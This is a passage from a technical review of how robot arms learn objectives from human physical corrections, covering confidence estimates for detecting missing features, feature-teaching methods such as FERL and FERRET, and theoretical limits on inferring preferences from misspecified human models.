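The study made the problem easier than it would be in a home. Participants knew exactly what to correct and had seen the correct result. The objects and the person stayed in the same places. The robot's objectives depended on only a few features, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show how performance would change in more complex settings.

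Bobu and colleagues withheld two features, height above the table and the angle of the cup. Both were among the three that people had corrected in the calibration recordings, so the study tested the detector on new people but not on a new kind of preference.

Bobu and colleagues also gave different instructions in the missing-feature tasks, telling participants to correct any additional unwanted changes in the robot's path. This was a reasonable way to expose unintended learning, but it may have widened the gap in how far the weights travelled. With the standard update, one mistaken change could prompt another push, which changed the weights again.

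### Later tests and uses

The closest later test, *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), uses a different kind of human input. A person steers a robot arm while the robot infers the intended task and helps. The robot estimates a separate β for each known task, based on how much worse the person's movement is than the best movement for that task. If β is low even for the most likely task, the robot leaves the person in full control.

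In one trial, a person moved the arm along the best path to a goal that was missing from the robot's list. The probability of one of the listed goals quickly rose to almost 1, so a robot that relied on that probability would have taken over and steered to the wrong place. The estimates of β stayed low for all the listed goals, so a robot that used them would have left the person in control.

Eleven people then used a keyboard to steer a simulated JACO arm to a known goal, to an unknown goal, and to pour from a cup at an unknown location. Zurek and colleagues compared their method with no assistance and with an older method that fixes β and helps more as the arm approaches the predicted goal. In the two unknown tasks, people pressed fewer keys (p = 0.0005) and stayed closer to the intended path (p = 0.005) with the new method than with the older one.

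Unlike the 2018 and 2020 papers, this study included formal tests of non-inferiority. For the known goal, the new method was no worse than the older one within a margin of 0.065 on effort and 0.26 on error. For the unknown tasks, it was no worse than having no assistance, but the margins on error were much wider, at 1.4 for the unknown goal and 4.5 for pouring. Zurek and colleagues don't explain why losses that large would be acceptable. They also caution that a very clumsy person pursuing a known goal might appear to be doing something new.

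Other papers use β̂ without measuring how reliable it is. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) and its journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), use a low estimate as the signal that a person should teach the robot a new feature. The 2020 experiments concern the quality of what the robot learns after that signal. Lourenço and colleagues use the same formula to separate missing features from features that fail when an object moves. They demonstrate this in a simulation with pushes from a computer cursor, and they have to tune the threshold for a low β̂ in advance.

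More recent work from Bobu's group addresses a different problem, features that people demonstrated poorly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β to represent how consistently people attend to it. Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names them and asks for new demonstrations. It chooses from a list of candidate features, so it can't find one that is missing from the list. In simulations, it performed nearly as well as a robot that was told which feature people had neglected.

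Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people and a real Franka arm. The quality of the learned objective, on a normalised scale, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when people only watched its current behaviour. The explanation always named the correct feature, so the study didn't test detection of the neglected feature with real people. The gain also depended on giving the new demonstrations more weight for the named feature, so a robot that named the wrong feature would apply the extra weight to the wrong one. Without this weighting, quality fell by 0.017 even with the explanation.

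A paper from a separate group is relevant to the demonstrations in which people avoided their body and the laptop at once. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) placed a cup next to a laptop and tried to teach a robot to avoid only the laptop. They created the training examples themselves and didn't test β̂. When they moved the arm away in the examples, all the models they tried learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they kept the arm's path fixed and moved the laptop instead, one of the models learned a feature close to the correct one.

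## What should an agent do with a correction it cannot explain?

A low estimate of β shows that a robot's objectives don't account for a push, but not what the robot should do next. Bobu and colleagues (2020) suggest that the robot could stop and ask, discard the push and carry on, or account for its doubt when planning its movement. The damped update, a fast approximation of the third response, is the only one they tested with people. None of these responses gives the robot the feature it lacks, and later work has mostly tried to add it.

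### Ask, discard, or plan with the doubt

Bobu and colleagues recommend that a robot doing a task with a person, such as carrying an object, stop and ask whenever the yes-or-no test described earlier flags the person's input. They don't specify what the robot should ask or how it could use an answer that refers to something outside its features.

They suggest discarding unexplained corrections for robots that work close to a person and are corrected occasionally. The robot runs the same test but ignores the flagged push and continues with its task. In the cup example, the robot does not wrongly infer that the woman wants the cup lower, but it keeps carrying the cup too close to her.

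Planning under the joint belief needs no threshold. After a push u, the robot looks for the path ξ with the lowest average cost, where the average covers all its objectives:

minimise Σ P(θ | u) C_θ(ξ)

P(θ | u) is the posterior for each objective, summed over all values of β. If the push fits so badly that all the probability moves to β = 0, this posterior equals the prior, and the robot chooses the path it would have chosen without the push. Planning with the doubt then ignores the person, just as discarding does. The two responses differ when β is low but not zero, because planning with the doubt still lets the push have a small effect on the plan.

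Under this formula, doubt about the weights doesn't make a robot move more carefully. The cost is a weighted sum of features, so the average cost of a path is its cost under the average weights. A robot that gives a probability of one half each to "stay near the table", (0, 1, 0), and "avoid the laptop", (0, 0, 1), plans the same path as a robot that is certain of the weights (0, 0.5, 0.5). The quadcopter described earlier did become more careful, but its doubt was about where the person would walk.

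Bobu and colleagues also propose multiplying each cost by its β before averaging, so that the robot prioritizes the parts of the task it is most confident about. This helps if confidence differs between objectives. If β is equally low for all of them, every cost shrinks by the same factor and the best path stays the same.

A more thorough planner would treat the weights and β as hidden facts and choose some actions to learn about them. Bobu and colleagues note that such planning is too slow for large, realistic problems. Even with a faster planner, the weights would apply only to the listed features, which don't include the woman's distance from the arm, so the robot couldn't learn that this distance matters.

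### Yielding to a push and learning from it

A robot can give way to a push without learning from it. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) distinguishes research on how a robot should react to contact from research on what it should infer from it. A robot can react by yielding through impedance control, pausing, backing away or following the person's hand. What it infers affects its behaviour after the person lets go.

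In the robot built by Bobu and colleagues, β affects only the learning. If the robot discards the woman's push, the arm still yields, but she has to push again or keep holding it. Discarding the push does fairly little harm because the controller has already let the arm move, whereas an agent that discarded a spoken order to stop would carry on.

### Teaching the robot the missing feature

Until 2020, as *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* puts it, a robot that detected a missing feature could only skip the update or stop the task. Feature expansive reward learning, or FERL, adds another option. Bobu and colleagues designed it so that a low β̂ prompts the robot to request a type of input made for teaching a single feature. The procedure has five steps:

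1. A person pushes the arm, and the robot calculates β̂. If β̂ is at or above a threshold ε, the robot updates its weights as usual.
2. If β̂ is below ε, the robot asks for feature traces. In each trace, the person guides the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, she starts above the laptop and moves the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance.
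3. A small neural network learns a function φ that assigns each state of the robot and its surroundings a feature value.
4. The robot adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero.
5. The robot returns to the original push, updates its weights with the longer list and plans a new path.

The network doesn't need the person to put numbers on the feature. It learns from comparisons between states, using a formula similar to the human model:

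P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training makes this probability high whenever s comes before s′ in the same trace, so one trace supplies many examples. A trace of 31 states, the average in the 2022 experiments, contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten such traces contain 4,650. The network also learns to give all starting points about the same value, and likewise all end points. Comparing the ten starting points with each other, and the ten end points with each other, adds another 90 pairs.

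Suppose the woman with the cup has taught the robot a new feature, closeness to her body. The robot can now learn what she meant by her original push, which it couldn't explain before. That push lowered the total for closeness from 9 to 4 and the total for table distance from 10 to 8. FERL changes only the weight of the feature that changed most, so with α at 0.1, the weight on closeness rises from 0 to 0.5 and the weight on table distance stays the same.

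#### How much teaching it takes

Bobu and colleagues first tested FERL with traces from an expert who knew how the algorithm worked. The expert taught a JACO arm six features, and the researchers checked the results on 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from the traces. Height above the table and closeness to the laptop needed only about four traces each. With ten traces, the network learned only the general shape of a harder feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects.

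The network's input contained either the positions of the robot's joints and the objects or the orientation of the robot's hand. Training on both was difficult because the network picked up accidental correlations. The researchers therefore had to decide in advance which kind of information a feature would depend on, and an ordinary user couldn't be expected to do this.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using a mouse to drag the arm through ten traces per feature. Their features were much more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.0964), although Bobu and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that they are equally good.

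The researchers also compared FERL with a neural network that learned the whole objective from demonstrations. Both methods already had two features and lacked a third. FERL came closer to the true objective at every amount of data tested, from one to ten traces or demonstrations, even though a demonstration contained about twice as many states as a trace. FERL also did better when it used the features taught by the 12 novices and the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, though an expert supplied the corrections that set FERL's weights.

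The advantage was less reliable when the robot started with no features. When experts taught the features, FERL was more accurate overall, but the two methods produced equally good behaviour for an objective with a single simple feature. When novices taught them, the study found no significant difference between the methods. Errors in several learned features seem to add up, so the evidence is stronger for extending a mostly adequate list of features than for building one from nothing.

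In all these tests, the researchers told people which feature to teach, and in the user study they also demonstrated it beforehand. The 2020 paper assumes that people who have just corrected a robot know what they were trying to correct. That is plausible for distance from a laptop, but the paper acknowledges that with something like comfort, people might not know how to teach the feature even if they could name it.

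Mehta and Losey train neural networks to learn an objective directly from the state of the robot and its surroundings, so they don't need a list of features that might be incomplete. The networks learn from demonstrations, corrections and rankings. The training method generates slightly altered versions of whatever the person did and teaches the networks to score the person's version higher. This assumes that every correction is better than its alternatives, so even a clumsy push is treated as an improvement.

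### When the feature exists but no longer fits

A low β̂ doesn't always mean a feature is missing. Suppose a robot learned to avoid a laptop in the middle of the table, and someone has since moved the laptop to the side. The learned feature may still be tied to the old position. If so, a person's push away from the laptop's new position would produce a low β̂, and under FERL she would be asked to teach a feature that the robot, in a sense, already has.

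Lourenço and colleagues add a test that separates these cases. It relies on knowing how far each object has moved. In its calculations, the robot shifts the planned and corrected paths to where the laptop used to be. It then works out the smallest push that would have had the same effect on each feature there and calculates a new confidence, β̂_Δ, from the wasted effort.

In their simulation, the robot had learned one feature for a laptop and another for a vase. At the laptop's new position, both feature totals were zero before and after the push, so neither feature could explain the push. After the shift, the push lowered the laptop total from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the vase total at zero. The smallest push that reproduced the change in the laptop feature equaled the actual push, so no effort counted as wasted and β̂_Δ was high. For the vase feature, the smallest push was no push at all,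 so all the person's effort counted as wasted and β̂_Δ was low. The robot concluded that the first feature belonged to the laptop.

The two diagnoses call for different repairs. If β̂_Δ is high for some feature, the robot moves that feature along with the object and needs no further teaching. If β̂_Δ is low for every feature, the robot asks for traces, as in FERL. Asking for traces in the first case would waste the person's time and give the robot a second laptop feature, then a third when the laptop moved again. Lourenço and colleagues warn that such a growing list of features can lead to accidental correlations and wrong learning later.

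The opposite mistake is to move an old feature when the robot needs a new one. The robot can sometimes catch this mistake, because it recalculates β̂ for the same push after the repair and can find that the push is still unexplained. This check is weaker if the robot doesn't know which object has moved. Lourenço and colleagues suggest that it could then try the shift for each known object in turn, but every extra attempt is another chance for a feature to match by accident.

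The demonstration involved two objects and two features, and it assumed that each push was about one feature. Lourenço and colleagues leave open how a robot could tell a faulty feature from a faulty model of the human.

### Asking about features the robot already has

An objective can also be wrong because people taught a listed feature badly. If someone's demonstrations move a cup past a laptop at widely varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues point out that the demonstrations alone can't show which is true, so they use a targeted question to find out.

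To decide what to ask about, the robot compares how much each feature varies with how much it varies for simulated demonstrators who either pursue or ignore that feature. It then looks for the set of neglected features that best fits the variation across all the features. The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight, so a language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.

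In the user study described earlier, the benefit of naming the neglected feature depended on giving that feature extra weight in the new demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same weighting to demonstrations from people who got no guidance or only saw the robot's current behaviour, the differences were no longer significant (all p-values were at least 0.183). Naming the feature is still useful, because without it there is no good reason to assume that people paid attention to it. People who only watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn. But naming the feature didn't reduce people's workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it.

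A second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with simple choices. It argues that someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature shouldn't have to demonstrate it again, so the robot shows her two paths and asks which she prefers.

To choose useful pairs, the robot first revises its beliefs about the weights. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about well-covered features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of paths it expects to learn the most from asking about. The two paths tend to differ in the neglected features, because most of the robot's remaining uncertainty is about those.

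Merker and colleagues simulated two tabletop tasks with either one or two neglected features, which gave 20 combinations. Revising the beliefs improved results over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination. In a study with 12 people, who each answered ten questions per task, revising the beliefs and naming the neglected feature each improved the learned objective (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when used with the other.

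People also rated choosing between paths as less physically demanding, at 3.8 compared with 31.7 for giving demonstrations in the earlier study. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 compared with 24.2, wasn't significant. The two studies used different groups of people, and those who chose between paths watched simulations instead of handling a real arm.

In simulations with one neglected feature, results improved over the first few questions but then declined when the robot kept directing attention to that feature. The answers showed how the person felt about the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

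Like the first method, this one needs a list of candidate features that includes the neglected one. If distance from the woman isn't on the list, the robot can't construct a useful pair of paths based on it. The study of preference questions also gave the robot the correct diagnosis in every condition, so it tested the questions but not whether the robot could tell when to ask them.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

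A push on a robot's arm is ambiguous partly because it changes several things at once. Pushing the arm away from a laptop may also lengthen the arm's path, change its posture and move it farther from the edge of the table. Ngui and colleagues therefore let the person correct the scene rather than the arm. The robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges objects until the movement is acceptable. Speed and posture stay the same, so they can't explain the correction.

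Ngui and colleagues' method, FERRET, builds on FERL and learns new features from traces in which either the robot's arm or an object moves. It can learn preferences that FERL can't represent, such as avoiding the laptop only when the robot is carrying an open cup. To teach this preference, they provided traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. FERL has no input for whether the cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both. All three FERRET models learned to distinguish them, and two had almost no error for the closed cup.

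No single model did best at everything. When they learned from moved objects, the two models that handled the closed cup best overestimated the area around the laptop that the robot should avoid. The third learned that area consistently from both kinds of trace. It was also the only model to benefit from moving the laptop in the earlier test, where a cup stood beside it.

FERRET doesn't need a list of finished features, but a designer still has to specify the types of objects and their attributes, such as open, fragile or hot. It couldn't learn a preference that depends on an attribute nobody specified. Moving an object can also be ambiguous, since moving a laptop away from the arm may also move it away from a vase. Ngui and colleagues have not yet tested whether people would choose to correct a scene this way.

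### What each response costs when the detector is wrong

The detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a push that one of the robot's objectives explains, or it can miss by accepting a push that none of them explains.

| Response | After a correct alarm | After a false alarm | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask | The person can explain, but the robot may be unable to use the answer | A needless interruption | The robot changes the wrong weight |
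| Discard the push | No wrong learning, but the problem remains | The robot loses a valid correction | The robot changes the wrong weight |
| Plan under the joint belief | Little wrong learning, but the problem remains | A valid correction has too little effect | The wrong weight changes the plan |
| Ask for feature traces | The robot gains the missing feature | Needless teaching and perhaps a duplicate feature | The robot changes the wrong weight |

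When the robot fails to detect a correction it cannot explain, it treats the push as an ordinary correction and never asks for help. A miss therefore does about the same harm whatever response the robot would use if it had detected the problem. Better questions and better teaching methods only affect what happens after an alarm.

Discarding poorly explained input is especially harmful when false alarms come from something many people do. In the table task described earlier, the robot could clearly identify the right objective only by combining all 12 demonstrations, which it could not have done if it had discarded poorly explained ones one at a time.

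Targeted questions have a similar weakness. Merker and colleagues found that if the robot wrongly treats a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information and performs worse until new answers replace that information.

A robot could save effort by asking a short question before it requests any teaching. Suppose that learning from an unexplained push carries a loss of 10 units, requesting a set of traces a loss of 5, and asking a short question a loss of 1. If the probability that the push is unexplained is 0.3, the expected loss is 3 for learning as usual and 5 for requesting traces immediately. Asking first, and requesting traces only if the person confirms that something is missing, has an expected loss of 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5. With these numbers, asking first has the lowest expected loss for any probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Merker and colleagues suggest a similar extension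 of their first method, in which the robot would ask whether a feature matters before it collects more demonstrations.

The robot needs a realistic probability to make this choice. In the earlier worked example, the sideways push had a 0.9 probability of being unexplained, which was high enough to request traces immediately. It was that high only because the robot started from a prior of one half. If only one correction in 20 were unexplained in a given home, the same β̂ would give a probability of about 0.32, and the robot should ask first. If it were one in 50, the probability would be about 0.16, and learning as usual would be the best choice.

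## What else can make a correction look explained or unexplained?

A low β̂ can have several causes, which call for different responses. The robot may lack the objective behind the push, or its human model may be wrong. The person may have slipped, may have changed her mind, or may be trying to mislead the robot. One push is rarely enough to tell which, but a series of pushes may show a pattern.

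| Cause of the poor fit | Example | Likely pattern over many pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing objective | She wants more room, and the robot has no feature for her distance | The misfit changes when she moves to another seat |
| Wrong human model | She wants the cup lower but can only reach the arm at an angle | The misfit looks similar whichever feature she corrects |
| Ordinary error | She wants the cup lower and her hand slips | The misfit varies in direction and averages out |
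| Change of mind or deception | She wanted the cup lower, but now wants it away from the laptop | Each push may fit well, but no single objective fits them all |

A change of mind may not lower β̂. If the woman first pushes straight down and later straight away from the laptop, both pushes are efficient and get a high β̂. Bobu and colleagues assume that a person's preferences stay consistent and leave changes of mind to future work. Deception is even harder to detect, because someone who wants the robot to learn the wrong height only has to push efficiently in the wrong direction to get a high β̂.

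### A wrong human model looks like a missing objective

Bobu and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish a wrong objective space from a wrong human model. The method uses P(u | θ, β), which combines an assumption about what the person wants with an assumption about how she acts on it. If a push is improbable under every θ, one of the two assumptions is probably wrong, but the probability doesn't show which.

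In the earlier worked example, a push of 4 sideways and 4 down had a β̂ of only 0.0625 because the robot counted the sideways part as wasted effort. Suppose the woman only wanted the cup lower. From her chair she would have to lean across the table to push straight down, so a diagonal push was easier. The robot's formula, λ‖u‖², treats effort as equal in every direction. With a formula that reflected her reach, the diagonal push could be the easiest way to lower the cup, and the wasted effort would be zero. The same push would then look perfectly explained, even though the robot's list of objectives hadn't changed.

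Demonstrations have a similar problem, which Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace to the way the Boltzmann model counts alternatives. Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both paths are equally good. The model gives each a probability of 0.5. If two more paths on the right become available, almost identical to the first, the probability of going left falls to 0.25. Their alternative model, LESS, divides the weight of each path by the number of similar paths:

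p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′

R(ξ) is the reward of path ξ, and s(ξ, ξ′) measures how similar the features of ξ are to those of another path ξ′. Three nearly identical paths on the right then count as roughly one option, so the probability of going left stays near 0.5.

An online experiment compared the two predictions. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of people went left. When the right side had three good paths instead of one, the Boltzmann model predicted 23% would go left and LESS predicted 47.5%. Of the 37 people who saw this version, 41% went left, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be between about 26% and 57%, so the result is better evidence against the Boltzmann model than for the exact form of LESS.

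The choice of model can also change β. Suppose that, under one of the robot's objectives, a demonstrated path has a cost of 1, and the only alternatives are a better path with a cost of 0 and a worse one with a cost of 4. The best-fitting β is about 0.27. Now replace the better path with ten nearly identical copies. The demonstration's cost is now above the average of all twelve paths, so the best-fitting β under the Boltzmann model drops to zero. LESS counts the ten copies as one path and still gives 0.27. The person's demonstration is the same in both cases, but under the Boltzmann model it looks random once the robot considers more versions of the better path.

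Bobu, Scobee and colleagues tested how well LESS and the Boltzmann model infer a known type of objective, using simulated demonstrations in a small grid world. Each model found the right objective more reliably than the other when the simulated people followed that model (p < 0.001 for both). They didn't test LESS as a way to detect missing objectives.

With real demonstrations on a robot arm, the comparison was less clear. The researchers repeated each inference with ten different samples of alternative paths and measured how much the conclusions varied. For single demonstrations of avoiding a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but the difference disappeared at 300 and 1,000. When they combined the demonstrations of all 12 participants, the Boltzmann model was more consistent at the smallest sample size. These results don't show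 which model was more accurate, because the researchers had no independent record of what each person wanted.

"LESS is More" also tested removing two features from the robot's model, the average horizontal and vertical positions of a path. LESS still did better than the Boltzmann model when the simulated people followed LESS. But these features had no effect on the reward and affected only which paths the simulated people regarded as similar, so the experiment didn't test a robot that lacks a feature people care about, such as distance from their body.

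### What more observation can't settle

A robot might try to learn the human model and the objective together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate them. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns it into a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation. Their first theorem has two parts:

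- For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that it can produce, some reward function R gives p(R) = π.

The proof of the first part uses a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. A woman with this planner would push the arm sideways whether she wanted more room, wanted a lower cup, or had no preference.

When a robot's model explains a push poorly, the first part means that the robot can always keep its list of objectives and change its human model. The second part means that it can often keep its human model and add an objective instead. Observing the person further can't show which repair is right, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows the person's entire policy. A low β̂ is therefore evidence of a missing objective only if the designer assumes something about how people act.

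Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. In any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are about as short as any that fit:

- The person wants nothing and acts out of pure habit.
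- She values each action she takes for its own sake and always picks the one she values most.
- She dislikes each action she takes and always picks the one she dislikes most.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function makes the explanation hardly any longer. For example, "she wants more room and pushes sensibly" is about as simple as "she wants less room and always does the opposite of what would help". The researchers also conjecture, but don't prove, that the explanation people would regard as reasonable is longer than the absurd ones.

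They conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about wants or rationality that it can't get from observation. The method of Bobu and colleagues makes one by requiring that β not be negative. In the human model, replacing θ with −θ and β with −β leaves every probability unchanged, so if β could be negative, the robot could interpret a push away from the laptop as a failed attempt to get closer to it. The requirement sensibly excludes that interpretation, but the pushes themselves don't justify excluding it.

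### How wrong can the human model be?

Even if the right objective is on the list, a wrong human model can lead to the wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless. In their framework, a person with the true reward function R* acts according to a process g, while the learner assumes a process f. The learner finds a reward function R_H that satisfies

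f(R_H) = g(R*)

and its human model is robust to the error if R_H is always equivalent to R*.

The Boltzmann model's robustness depends on what "equivalent" means. If R_H only has to favour the same best behaviour as R*, the model is robust to any person who takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often. If R_H has to rank all possible behaviours correctly, the model is robust only to a wrong value of β. These conditions are exact, so any other error can lead the learner to the wrong reward function.

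The woman in the chair might not meet even the weaker condition. If her most common push isn't the best one by the robot's standard, the robot could learn from many such pushes and adopt an objective with a different best path. Random slips do less harm, as long as the best push is still the most common.

The equation also shows why a good fit doesn't guarantee that the learner has found the right objective. R_H reproduces the person's behaviour exactly, so a learner that checks only fit would find nothing wrong. If the reward function is unrestricted, the Boltzmann model can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability. A poor fit can therefore appear only because the designer has limited the objective space, for example to three features. A robot with unlimited objectives would always find an explanation, but that explanation would sometimes be wrong.

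Small errors in the human model can also have large effects on the inferred reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1. A human model is robust to small changes in behaviour only if reward functions that are far apart always produce clearly different behaviour. The paper proves that no continuous human model has this property when the reward function can be almost anything. The Boltzmann model is continuous, so an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead to an inferred reward function almost as far from the true one as possible.

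Two further theorems concern the discount rate, which determines how much less a person values later rewards, and the learner's model of how actions change the world. Under mild conditions, even a tiny error in either can produce a distance of at least 0.5, about what one would expect from two unrelated reward functions. For a robot arm, the closest counterpart to an error in the learner's model is a mistake in the rule that bends the planned path in the direction of a push.

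These proofs apply to a finite number of states and actions and mostly to a very wide range of reward functions, so they don't carry over directly to a robot arm with three features. Skalse and Abate point out that a narrower range might remove some of the worst cases, but it would still have to include the true reward function. A short list of features therefore limits the errors that a wrong human model can cause, but is more likely to omit what the person wants.

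Better human models would help with both problems. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews two ways to build them. Some researchers add known biases, such as the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and an empirical study found that errors in the learned reward shrink as the human model improves. Others learn the human model from data, which has proved difficult in practice. Skalse and Abate consider an error-free human model unrealistic except in very narrow tasks.

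### When every push looks perfect

In the formula for β̂, a push looks inefficient only if a smaller push would have had the same effect on the robot's features. If the known features together determine the push completely, no smaller push exists. The smallest push u* then equals the actual push u, the wasted effort is zero, and β̂ has no upper limit. Every correction then looks perfectly efficient, even if the person made it for a reason the robot can't represent.

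In the worked example, this takes only one more feature. Suppose the robot knows the cup's height and its distance from a laptop, which changes only when the arm moves sideways. Each push has two components, and each feature now determines one of them.

| Push (sideways, down) | β̂ from height alone | β̂ from laptop distance alone | β̂ from both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 4 | 4 | 0.0625 | No upper limit |
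| 4, 0.5 | 0.0625 | 4 | No upper limit |
| 4, 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | No upper limit |

Bobu and colleagues avoid the problem in the last column by estimating β separately for each feature, so a long list of features doesn't make every push look perfect. With a joint estimate, every push on a seven-joint arm would look perfect once there were seven features that changed independently.

Separate estimates don't fully solve the problem. The woman who wants more room pushes 4 sideways and 0.5 down, and the robot now has a laptop feature that explains her push well. The same confusion arose when people avoided their body and the laptop at once. The third row shows the opposite error. Someone who wants the cup lower and farther from the laptop might push 4 sideways and 4 down. Both wishes are on the robot's list, but neither explains the push alone, so β̂ is low for both.

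As the worked example showed, β̂ also falls when a person makes the same push harder. If the features change in proportion to the push, tripling its force triples both u and u*, so the wasted effort grows ninefold and β̂ falls to a ninth. Otherwise, the factor won't be exactly nine. A forceful correction can therefore look less explained than a gentle one, and the robot may learn least from someone who pushes hard because the correction matters to them.

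Both consequences are deductions from the formula, and the published experiments don't test them. A designer could avoid the second by using the ratio ‖u*‖² / ‖u‖² instead of the difference. Judged by height alone, the ratio is about 0.98 for the first push and 0.02 for the second, and it doesn't change with force. The ratio wouldn't solve the first problem, because it would still equal 1 for every push if the features together determined the push.

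### What happens as the evidence accumulates

Statisticians have studied what happens to Bayesian inference when no candidate is right. In 1966, Robert Berk showed that, under general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidate that is least wrong. The measure of wrongness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(θ) = Σ p(u) log [p(u) / P(u | θ)]

where p(u) is how often people really make the push u and P(u | θ) is how often the candidate predicts it.

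Suppose a woman who wants more room makes 100 pushes, 80 sideways and 20 down. The objective "stay near the table" predicts that 40% of the pushes will be sideways, and "move efficiently" predicts 10%. Their divergences from what she did are about 0.33 and 1.36, so the posterior favours "stay near the table" by more than 10⁴⁴ to 1. The robot is practically certain of that objective, even though the objective predicts half as many sideways pushes as she made.

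A posterior predictive check can reveal this. The statistician simulates new data from the fitted model and compares it with the real data. If "stay near the table" were right, about 40 of 100 pushes would be sideways, and the number would rarely differ from 40 by more than 10. The actual number was 80, so the model fails the check.

The robot with an adjustable β does better at first. At β = 0, it predicts 50 sideways pushes and 50 downward ones, which fits the actual pushes about 1.5 million times better than "stay near the table", so its confidence correctly falls to zero. But 80 sideways pushes out of 100 aren't random, and a predictive check would reject this model too. The check adds information that β can't provide. If the woman were merely clumsy, her pushes might pass as random. Since they don't, either she wants something that isn't on the list or the human model misses a regular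 habit.

A predictive check can miss a problem with the model, depending on what someone chooses to compare. For example, a check that counts only downward pushes in one seating position could miss a pattern that appears when the woman moves. Using the same data to fit and test the model also makes a failure harder to detect.

Generalised Bayesian updating takes another approach and reduces the influence of each observation:

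P(θ | u) ∝ P(u | θ)^η P(θ)

Setting the exponent η to 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian rule, and a smaller η makes the learner more cautious. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that ordinary Bayesian inference can favour worse and worse models as data accumulate, even in simple regression problems, if the model wrongly assumes that the noise is the same everywhere. Their method chooses η based on how well the learner predicts new observations from earlier ones, and it did much better on these problems.

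The damped update resembles this rule, because the robot arrives at the same update, θ′ = θ − αwΔΦ, if it raises the likelihood of the corrected path to the power w and keeps the same prior. So w acts like a separate η for each push. But w depends on the wasted effort and on calibration with other people, whereas Grünwald and van Ommen choose η by predictive success.

A smaller exponent slows the robot's mistake but doesn't correct it. With η at 0.1, the odds in favour of "stay near the table" after the woman's 100 pushes would be about 29,000 to 1 instead of 10⁴⁴ to 1. More pushes would still lead the robot to the same wrong answer.

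### What a sound test would need

Bobu and colleagues expect that detecting a missing objective will require many varied inputs when the objective space is large. Each input may fit some objective, but a wrong objective is less likely to fit all the inputs. A test should therefore check whether a single objective explains them all.

Suppose a person gives two demonstrations, with the laptop in a different place each time. The first has a probability of 0.9 if she wants to avoid the laptop and 0.001 if she wants to stay near the table. For the second, these probabilities are reversed. Each demonstration would have a probability of 0.1 if she moved at random. Both look well explained separately, but together they have a probability of 0.0009 under either objective and 0.01 under random movement, so random movement fits the pair about 11 times better. Two demonstrations with the laptop in the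 same place might not have revealed the conflict.

A change of mind could produce the same numbers, so the test also has to vary the scene and the timing separately. If the woman's apparent objective changes whenever the laptop moves and changes back when the laptop is put back, a missing objective is more likely. If her apparent objective changes once while everything else stays the same, she may want something different now.

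To tell a missing objective from a wrong human model, the robot needs evidence about how this particular person pushes. It could ask her to correct a few features it already knows, such as the height of the cup, and record how she pushes. If she pushes diagonally even when the task is only to lower the cup, a later diagonal push is weak evidence of a missing objective. This works only if she follows the instructions and pushes the same way when she has her own aims. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some such assumption is unavoidable.

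The test should also fit the objective to some corrections and check it against others, and it should account for repeated testing. If a threshold wrongly flags 5% of explained pushes and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 explained pushes is about 64%, so a robot that took a single flag as proof would soon ask for a feature it didn't need.

### Treating conflict as human error

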